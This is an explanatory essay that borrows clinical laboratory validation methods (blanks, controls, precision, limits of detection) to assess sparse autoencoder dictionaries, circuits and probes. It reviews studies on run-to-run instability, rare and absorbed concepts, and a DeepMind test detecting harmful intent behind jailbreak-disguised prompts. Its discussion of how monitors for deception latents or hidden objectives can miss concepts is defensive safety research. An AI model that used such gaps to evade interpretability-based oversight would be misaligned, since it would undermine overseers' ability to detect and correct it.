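1. Compare every measurement with a ladder of controls, from a floor and a matched set of random directions up to examples known to be positive.
2. When an intervention gives erratic results, check a different outcome that it should also change. Swapping content in a Llama model changed refusals erratically but changed the model's moral judgments consistently. The intervention worked, but the model was already refusing at least 83% of the requests, so refusals had little room to rise.
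3. Before running an experiment, calculate the smallest effect it could detect. For one planned repeat on Llama, the calculation showed that no feasible number of examples would settle the question.
4. Say at what layer a measurement was made relative to the layer where the model has already decided. A difference of 1.03 between Llama and OLMo shrank to 0.26 when the comparison moved from layer 16 to layer 12, because Llama had decided before layer 16.

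The evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the paper includes only the failures that somebody caught, so it cannot show how many the protocol would miss. A similar error reached one of the programme's own published papers and was caught by a fresh rereading rather than by the protocol.

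The paper covers projections and interventions, but its positive control is easy to apply to dictionaries too. Before a team takes an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that a model isn't being deceptive, it can run plainly deceptive texts through the model and check that the latent activates at the same layer and token.

A blank, meaning a control that should find little or nothing, is just as useful. Korznikov and colleagues made one by training dictionaries whose latents had to stay close to their random starting directions. On real activations, these dictionaries nearly matched ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out a labelled concept (0.69 against 0.72). If an almost random dictionary scores this well, a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything in the model.

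The blank is imperfect, though, because a latent could still turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on some tests. Their reconstruction score fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for ordinary dictionaries of the same JumpReLU design.

### Do results on planted features carry over?

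Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Dictionaries rest on the assumption that features are directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing shows much less, because a real model may contain structures that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

Even a failure is less decisive than this suggests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit they do not know how much overlap, correlation or hierarchy a real model has. They set the overlap to match a fairly small model with a billion features. By their calculation, a model with activations 6,000 numbers long would have less overlap than the benchmark even with ten trillion features. The benchmark may therefore be harder than a large model, judging by overlap alone.

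Several patterns seen in real dictionaries also appear in the benchmark. For example, the Matryoshka design learns good latents in both despite reconstructing poorly. This is encouraging evidence that results carry over, but researchers knew the patterns before the benchmark existed. A stronger test would be to improve a dictionary on the benchmark and then try it on a real model.

One of the benchmark's creators has tried this, and his post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the benchmark with occasional guidance. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the detectors trained on the right answers, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. On real language models the results were mixed. One of the main improvements, an encoder that refines its answer over several steps, seemed to break at the setting that had worked on the benchmark,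 and at gentler settings he could not tell any gain from noise.

He suspects that Claude tuned the design too closely to one synthetic model. The real-model scores are also noisy, and he estimates that testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. So the gains may still carry over, but a 10% improvement on the benchmark is not yet a reason to expect one elsewhere.

Laboratories test commutability by running two methods on both the reference material and real samples, and checking that the methods differ by the same amount on each. Interpretability researchers could do the same with dictionaries and supervised detectors. On SynthSAEBench, the detectors score about 0.09 higher in F1 than the dictionaries. If they led by a similar margin at recognising a feature such as French text in a real model, the benchmark would be a reasonable substitute for that kind of feature.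 Deception is harder to test this way, because training the detector would require examples that people had already labelled correctly.

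## Do two runs of the same tool give the same answer?

A laboratory needs a sample with a known value to measure bias, but it can measure precision just by repeating the measurement and seeing how closely the results agree. Regnault compared thermometers this way, and researchers can do the same with dictionaries and circuits from real models, even though they have no reference material for them.

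### What counts as a repeat

A laboratory's figure for precision depends on whether the run, the day or the laboratory changes between readings. The changes between dictionaries fall into similar levels, although this list is an analogy and not an established standard:

1. The same data and recipe with a new seed, like repeating an assay on another day.
2. A different dictionary size or sparsity, like changing the temperature of the reaction.
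3. Different training text or more of it, like a new batch of reagents.
4. A dictionary built by another team, like a comparison between laboratories.

Encoding the same text twice with a finished dictionary isn't on the list because the encoder is a fixed calculation and returns the same numbers. Scatter appears only when somebody trains the dictionary again, so a safety team that keeps using one published dictionary will never see it.

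### How to compare two dictionaries

A dictionary's latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one run has no particular connection to latent 7 in another. Researchers first calculate the cosine similarity between the directions of every possible pair of latents, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing, as in the MCC score for planted features. A pair counts as shared if its similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7.

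Suppose somebody retrains the three-topic dictionary with a new seed. The original directions for sport, money and France were at 0°, 120° and 240° around the circle, and the new ones turn out to be at 10°, 160° and 290°. The best pairing is:

| Original latent | Direction in the new run | Angle between them | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 0° | 10° | 10° | 0.98 |
| Money, 120° | 160° | 40° | 0.77 |
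| France, 240° | 290° | 50° | 0.64 |

The two runs share all three of their latents at a threshold of 0.6, two at 0.7 and only one at 0.8. The same two dictionaries could therefore agree on 100%, 67% or 33% of their latents, depending on the threshold.

The angles also affect the readings. If a text contains two units of France, the original France latent reads 2, but its partner in the new run reads only about 1.3. The new money latent reads 0.35, although the text has nothing to do with money.

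A threshold of 0.7 allows directions to be up to about 46° apart. Two directions in a plane could easily be that close by chance, but activations have many more dimensions. For activations 512 numbers long, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, put the average similarity of random directions at about 0.035, ignoring sign. A match at 0.7 is therefore more than a coincidence, but the two directions still differ considerably, since only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

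The choice of criterion can matter as much for real dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Both pairings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but for only 2% when both similarities also had to exceed 0.7.

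The one-to-one rule matters less. Some researchers match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so two latents can have the same match. Researchers who compared the two methods got nearly the same results from both.

### A new seed and nothing else

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder pairings both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

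For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. A curve fitted to these results levelled off above zero, so training more dictionaries might not produce a match for every latent.

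Dictionaries trained from different seeds shared fewer latents when they were larger or allowed more latents to be active at once, and more when they were trained longer. On GPT-2, dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty on activations shared more latents than TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k largest entries. Earlier studies suggested that seeds matter little, finding that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used the older penalty and smaller dictionaries.

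Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents were meaningless by scoring how well each latent's label distinguished texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also had good labels.

One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two latents was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have learned that a latent for those citations could exist. A good label shows that a latent responds consistently to something, but another run may not contain the same latent.

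### Stable and unstable latents

Comparing two runs gives one overall percentage but does not show which latents are reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated a reappearance rate for each latent. They compared decoder directions only, using the 0.7 threshold. A latent with a match in 57 of the other 95 dictionaries, for example, has a rate of 57/95, or 0.6.

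In their main set-up, 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of runs. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the criterion is looser, but the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

The designs differed considerably at similar levels of sparsity:

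| Design | Average active latents | Variance reconstructed | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design suffers from shrinkage, so in laboratory terms it is precise but biased. TopK avoids that bias but is less precise. Neither is better for every purpose, and ranking them by reconstruction alone would hide the trade-off.

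Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents and measured the damage to both. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing the unstable ones did much less damage. This test measures average importance, so it could miss a latent that rarely matters on ordinary text but matters in the few cases a safety team cares about.

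The labels differed too. Among latents with reasonably good labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", and stable ones responded more often to phrases like "no longer".

The reappearance rate also passed a test with a blank, in this case a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable latents collapsed in dictionaries trained on that model, as it should when there is nothing to find. Many labels still scored well, so the label scores failed the same test.

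#### The same region, divided differently

A latent may be missing from a second run because the second dictionary doesn't represent that part of the activations, or because it represents that part with different directions. For example, turning the three-topic dictionary by 60° gives directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each original latent is now 60° from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of directions span the same subspace (everything that can be built by combining them), which here is a plane.

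Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. They also tested the idea on artificial activations made from 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

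In GPT-2, however, the region is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two runs that share such a broad region agree much less closely than two runs that share a plane. The researchers also caution that the artificial example shows how instability could arise, but does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

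To make latents more stable across runs, they pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the method requires training several dictionaries instead of one, and some latents became less reproducible again during the final training.

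### More data, other settings and other teams

If instability came only from too little training data, more data would remove it. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. The share of latents that matched the 500-million-token version rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for the older ReLU design.

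Reconstruction came close to the large-data version's much sooner, so a team could stop training once the reconstruction score looked good and still have a dictionary with mostly different latents.

These figures probably overstate the agreement between the smaller dictionaries. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, such as 2782 and 2782. This would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of latents, so both runs may have started from the same random weights. If so, changing the seed as well as the data would reduce the agreement further.

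The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on ever more data will agree if several conditions hold. One is that the best possible dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its latents. If several different dictionaries score equally well, no amount of data will make the runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found a limit of this kind in practice. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

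Jedryszek and Crook tried changing the training objective instead. They added a penalty on the size of the dictionary's own weights:

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

This penalty is separate from the usual one on the activations. On Pythia-70M, another small research model, it raised the share of latents common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, and the 35% is a share of only those that survived. The most closely examined dictionary had 1,699 of its 16,384 latents left. At 35%, about 600 of those would be shared, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did.

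Jedryszek and Crook also added latents' directions to the model's activations while it wrote text, and checked whether the text moved towards the labelled concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 surviving latents they sampled, which had no usable label. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8%. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small one without the penalty to check. They also warn that losing so many latents is a problem for uses that need comprehensive coverage.

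None of these studies had two teams build the same dictionary from the same written recipe, which would be the closest equivalent to a comparison between laboratories. The nearest evidence comes from two teams that applied nearly the same matching rule to small Pythia models. One found that 42% of latents were shared, and the other found under 2%. The models, the place in the network and the training settings all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the teams. For a clinical assay, a gap like this would be a reason to send both laboratories the same samples.

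### How much do circuits vary?

Circuits, meaning the sets of connections between a model's components that matter most for a task, have a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers change the prompts or the settings used to find them.

To score a connection, researchers replace the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt and measure the change in the output. Doing this for every connection takes too long in most models, so they usually use a method called edge attribution patching, which estimates the change from local slopes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

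Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits of 20 connections have 12 in common, the index is 12/28, or 0.43.

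They changed the prompts in three ways:

- They drew 100 new sets at random from the original prompts, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56.
- They generated new sets of prompts of the same kind, which gave an overlap of 0.79.
- They reworded the prompts, which gave 0.80, but they did not do this for the verb task.

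An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The resampled circuits also reproduced the model poorly, giving a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. Some of the instability may therefore come from poor circuits rather than from good ones that differ.

One reason for the variation is that a connection's importance differs between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their average, and for the estimated scores it was often larger than the average. The variation in the exact scores is like the natural variation in patients' cholesterol, and the excess in the estimated scores is error added by the method. Roughly, if the total standard deviation is 1 times the average and the natural part is 0.5, the method's part is √(1² − 0.5²), or about 0.87. The method's variance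 is then three times the natural variance, while the participants at the Aspen conference would have allowed a quarter of the natural variance. Averaging over more prompts reduces both parts, as long as the method's errors are not all in the same direction.

The choice of settings had larger effects. For the year task on the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method. Six of the resulting circuits had error rates of about 20%, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28 connections. The overlap between the smallest and the largest was 0.086, which at those sizes means 3 shared connections. Two researchers could therefore publish very different circuits for the same behaviour and have no basis in the error rates for choosing between them.

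The index can also exaggerate disagreement. Another circuit with 16 connections had an overlap of 0.57 with the 28-connection one, which implies that all 16 were among the 28. The two circuits differed only in the 12 extra connections in the larger one. Reporting how many of the smaller circuit's connections appear in the larger one would distinguish these cases.

Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. They call this threshold tentative. Fit-for-purpose validation would also require the threshold to be set for a particular use, and this one isn't. An overlap of 0.6 may be enough if the circuit is only used to suggest experiments, while 0.9 may be too low if a company relies on one of the missing connections.

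They did not test attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it does not depend on averaging over prompts. But its nodes are the latents of one trained transcoder, and retraining with a new seed could replace some of them. Testing this would require training the transcoder with several seeds and comparing the graphs for the same prompt.

### What can survive an unstable dictionary?

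Instability across runs undermines claims that a particular latent is one of the model's own units. If a researcher finds a "deception" latent in one dictionary and has not looked for it in another, the latent may depend as much on the random seed as on the model. The minimum check is to train a few more dictionaries with different seeds and report how often the latent reappears.

A high rate would still not prove the claim, because every run may make the same mistake. For example, the merged "blue square" latent could reappear in all 96 runs even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

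Variation between runs weakens claims that a concept is absent more than claims that it is present. If a concept had a latent in half of all runs, a single dictionary would miss it half the time, but five would all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the latent appeared in only 5% of runs, a company would need 59 dictionaries for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

Differences between runs are less of a problem for a team that flags transcripts with a fixed dictionary. The team has measured the error rates of those particular latents, and until it retrains the dictionary, it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced them. Researchers who use latents only to propose experiments also face little risk, and may even benefit from several runs because each can lead to experiments that the others don't.

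Claims about groups of latents or about effects could be more robust than claims about single latents, but there is less evidence for this. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report such a case in small networks trained to solve six physics equations, such as the one for the spread of heat. Matched latents from dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.35, and only 1.5% exceeded 0.7. They also removed single latents and measured the share of the equation's space and time that received 80% of the resulting change. They report that this share was stable for four of the six equations, with a standard deviation below 0.05.

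This does not settle whether two runs of the same tool agree, because they compared different networks, not different dictionaries of the same network. The table they cite also lists standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.33. Their control is unconvincing too, because by their own formula, removing matched random latents had a more concentrated effect than removing the chosen ones for four of the six equations, although they present these results as favourable.

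A better test would train several dictionaries on one network, choose a latent from each by the same written rule, and compare the effects of removing it. If removing the best "refusal" latent lowered refusals by 48, 50 and 52 percentage points in three dictionaries, the effect would be reproducible even if the three directions had little in common. If the figures were 10, 35 and 50, a researcher with only one dictionary could not tell whether their figure was typical.

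## How rare can a concept be before a dictionary misses it?

A dictionary may lack a latent for a concept because of the random seed used in training or because the concept rarely appeared in the training text. Laboratories have a similar problem with traces of a substance, so they work out the smallest amount each test can detect.

### Limits for a laboratory test

A blood sample that contains none of the target usually gives a small reading anyway. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain CLSI's method for telling such readings apart from real traces:

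limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-concentration sample

If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of readings from blanks fall below the limit of blank, and 95% of readings from samples at the limit of detection fall above the limit of blank. The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration at which bias and precision also meet goals the laboratory set in advance. It can equal the limit of detection or be much higher.

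In an invented test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, blanks average 1 nanogram per litre (ng/L) with a standard deviation of 1, and samples with a little troponin have a standard deviation of 1.2. The limit of blank is 1 + 1.645 × 1, or about 2.6 ng/L, and the limit of detection is 2.6 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 4.6 ng/L. If the laboratory wants a coefficient of variation of at most 20% and the standard deviation stays at 1.2, the limit of quantitation is 1.2 / 0.2, or 6 ng/L, provided the bias there is also acceptable. A reading of 5 ng/L therefore means troponin is very probably present, but it doesn't measure the amount as precisely as the laboratory wants.

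As a shortcut, many laboratories have measured about 20 blanks and set the limit of detection two standard deviations above the mean. For the troponin test, that gives 3 ng/L, but a sample that truly contains 3 ng/L would read below this limit half the time. Armbruster and Pry quote critics who wrote that the shortcut "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Under CLSI's method, a manufacturer tests about 60 blanks and 60 low-concentration samples, on at least two instruments and two batches of reagent.

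A team could find the limit of blank for a single latent by running texts without the concept through the model. Most readings would be exactly zero, so a bell curve would not fit, and the team would instead set the limit at the reading that 95% of these texts stay below. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, shows why such a cut-off matters. When a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge, but other San Francisco landmarks also activated it weakly.

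### Concept frequency and dictionary size

A cut-off is useful only if the dictionary has a latent for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary.

Anthropic's researchers studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 names each for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model each name, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically described the concept. The researchers repeated this for dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and counted how often each name occurred in the training text.

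Common names usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The dividing line depended on how many latents were live, meaning ever active. A dictionary with N live latents had a 50% chance of covering a concept that made up slightly less than 1/N of the training tokens. For the largest dictionary, which had only about 12 million live latents, that was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by N, the three dictionaries' coverage curves nearly coincided.

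An even chance is a low standard. The nearest counterpart to a laboratory's limit of detection is the frequency at which a dictionary has a 95% chance of covering a concept. To estimate it, we need to know how steeply the curve rises. A simple formula for a curve of this shape is:

p / (1 − p) = (f × N)^s

Here p is the chance that the dictionary has a matching latent, f is the concept's frequency, N is the number of live latents, and s is the steepness. At p = 95% the left side is 19, so f has to be 19/N if s is 1, and about 4.4/N if s is 2. Both values of s are guesses.

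| Live latents | Even chance | 95% chance if s = 1 | 95% chance if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 53 million | 1 in 230 million |

Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to find a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. By this formula, that many latents would give only an even chance of finding it.

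The curve also relies on word counts that are unreliable for some concepts. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which works for "Paris" but also counts "lead" when it isn't the metal. Deception has no single word to count, so nobody can place it on the curve. The researchers also didn't report a blank, such as the same procedure applied to a dictionary that had learned nothing, to show how often a person would accept a label by chance.

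*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches the latents of image dictionaries to concepts that people had marked in the pictures. Even for untrained dictionaries, the matching score rose steadily as the size grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because more latents make a chance match more likely. The paper therefore subtracts the untrained score as a blank. It also reports that the method failed on a rare concept, birds with purple underparts, where none of the four retrieved images showed such a bird.

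Researchers know exactly how often planted features occur. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin assumes that a dictionary with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 features, which are the more common ones. That would be a sharp limit, whereas Anthropic's curve is gradual. Dictionaries can learn rare features, though. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a method called BeFOND achieved an F1 of about 0.95 on the rarest quarter of the planted features. It used a full-width dictionary, which apparently had room for every feature. Presumably no dictionary for a language model does.

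### Common concepts can go missing too

Dictionaries can also fail on common concepts. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and four co-authors tested dictionaries on the first letter of a word, a property that is never rare. They compared latents with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Many latents seemed to track a particular letter, but their accuracy varied widely, and no dictionary matched the probe.

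One reason is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for deception and a narrower one for tax fraud. Tax fraud nearly always involves deception, so training can add the deception direction to the tax fraud latent. One latent then activates instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty, as with the "blue square" latent. The deception latent still activates on lies, forged letters and fake identities, so its label looks right, but it does not activate on tax fraud. A team that tested it on 50 examples of lying would not notice the gap. Changing the dictionary's settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

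*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual way to measure the problem. Researchers find the latents that best pick out a letter, then count the words for which those latents fail even though the activation contains the letter. A latent counts as representing the letter if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is lenient, since a latent that missed 55% of the letter's words and was wrong 55% of the times it fired would pass.

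A concept can also be split across several latents. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. A team that monitored only one of the eleven could miss most mentions of the city. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant reviews. With the older ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 were easiest to recognise from several latents together. But when ReLU and TopK dictionaries were compared, the best result for 12 of the 15 came from a single TopK latent, so splitting depends partly on the dictionary's design.

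Finally, a concept may be in the activation but missing from the reconstruction. It is then part of the error, which attribution graphs represent with error nodes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites earlier work in which a linear function of the activation could predict much of this error. That suggests the dictionary missed directions it could in principle have learned.

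A dictionary that has no latent for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other latents. Anthropic's example is New York City, which a dictionary could describe by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

A team can find out which problem it has by training one linear probe for the concept on the original activations and another on the dictionary's reconstructions. If only the first probe detects the concept, the concept is in the reconstruction error. If both probes detect it but no single latent does, the dictionary has probably split or absorbed it. The probes need labelled examples, so this test works only for concepts that somebody thought to check.

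### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made these comparisons in 2025 for a concept that matters to safety, a user's intention to get help with something harmful. They studied Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

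The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

The best single latent was much worse and could not separate even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected it to generalize better than a probe, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

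Rarity could explain part of this, because the original dictionaries had never seen the model's own chat replies. The team fine-tuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the probe. They also added the detectors' training prompts to the fine-tuning data. This should have helped if the dictionaries had failed only because harmful requests were rare in their training text, but any effect was too small to tell from noise.

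Part of the problem was the reconstruction error. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A team that tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary lost almost nothing relevant.

Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and suspect that more than one is right. They add that the dictionaries indirectly helped the probe. Using a latent for question marks, the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this clue before training the detectors because the probe might have relied on it.

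Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a wider range of datasets. Dictionaries occasionally beat simpler methods, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. The interpretability company Goodfire objects that most such tests use clean labels and data much like the training data, which may understate how useful dictionaries are in practice. That objection applies less to the harmful-intent test, whose main result came from unfamiliar prompts.

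### Does training on one subject lower the limit?

A concept's frequency depends on the text. Suppose a rare disease comes up once in 100 million tokens of general text, and medical writing makes up 1% of that text but contains nearly all the mentions. In medical writing alone, the disease comes up about once in a million tokens. By Anthropic's rule, a dictionary trained on medical text would need about a million live latents, instead of 100 million, for a 50% chance of covering it.

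In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialised a dictionary for physics. They took a small sample of physics papers, searched a general collection of web text for similar passages, and briefly trained an existing dictionary on the 13.9 million tokens they found. They counted a token as covered if at least one latent made the model much more likely to write it. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, than a dictionary fine-tuned on general text. But a latent that makes the model more likely to write a word does not necessarily activate when the concept appears in a text.

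They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and common concepts contribute most to the average. Their alternative gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses:

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. This formula gives about 2.7 when t = 2 and gets closer to 3 as t increases. Dictionaries trained this way found more rare concepts, but their latents gave less precise control over the model.

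Muhamed and colleagues used a specialised dictionary to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst rose by 12.5%.

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on 195,000 medical questions and answers that accounted for 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose dictionaries. Less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, so fewer directions seemed to be missing. They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features that a subject requires. Their evidence does not establish this, because a good reconstruction can still leave out rare concepts. Also, about 183,000 of the examples come from one set of medical entrance exam questions, which may omit things that are routine in patients' records.

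Neither study measured how frequent a concept must be for a specialised dictionary to have a 95% chance of covering it, so nobody knows how far specialising lowers the limit. Specialising also requires knowing which texts to train on. A hospital can use medical text, but a company searching for a hidden objective doesn't know which texts would reveal it.

### What a search that finds nothing can establish

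Suppose a team has a latent for some concept and tests it on 30 texts in which they planted that concept. The latent is active on all 30. If it catches a share s of such texts, the chance of catching all 30 is s³⁰, which is about 4% when s is 0.9. The lowest value that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which s³⁰ = 0.05:

s = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

A perfect score on 30 planted cases only shows that the latent's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) is at least 90%. With one miss, the lower bound would be 85%. Anthropic scored about 1,000 activations for each of several latents to measure how often they fitted the latent's label, but found sensitivity much harder to measure because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

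The 30 cases test a latent that the team already has. For a concept that nobody planted, we must also allow for the chance that the dictionary has no latent for it. If that chance is 5% and a latent, when there is one, would catch 90% of cases, the expected sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%.

Rare cases also make false alarms more costly. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the concept, and the latent has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it stays silent on 99% of the other transcripts. In a million transcripts:

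| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the concept | 100 | 90 |
| Do not contain it | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. For half of the flags to be right, the latent could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless transcripts. To show that it meets this standard, the team would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

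A laboratory's usual limit lets through 5% of blanks, which here would produce about 50,000 false flags, far too many. To let through only 1 blank in 10,000, a laboratory would replace the multiplier 1.645 with about 3.72, raising the troponin test's limit of blank from 2.6 to 4.7 ng/L. But with 60 blanks, it would have to assume that the bell curve holds far beyond anything it had measured. Even the harmful-intent probe, with an AUROC of 0.999, might rank about 10 in 10,000 harmless prompts above a typical harmful one.

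Suppose reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and find no real case. If the concept appeared at a rate r, the expected number of cases caught would be r × 1,000,000 × 0.9. Finding none is plausible at 95% confidence only if that number is below about 3, so the concept appears in at most about 3 transcripts per million, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it. If the latent's sensitivity were 10% instead of 90%, the same search would only rule out rates above about 30 per million. If the dictionary had no latent for the concept, the search would put no limit on the rate.

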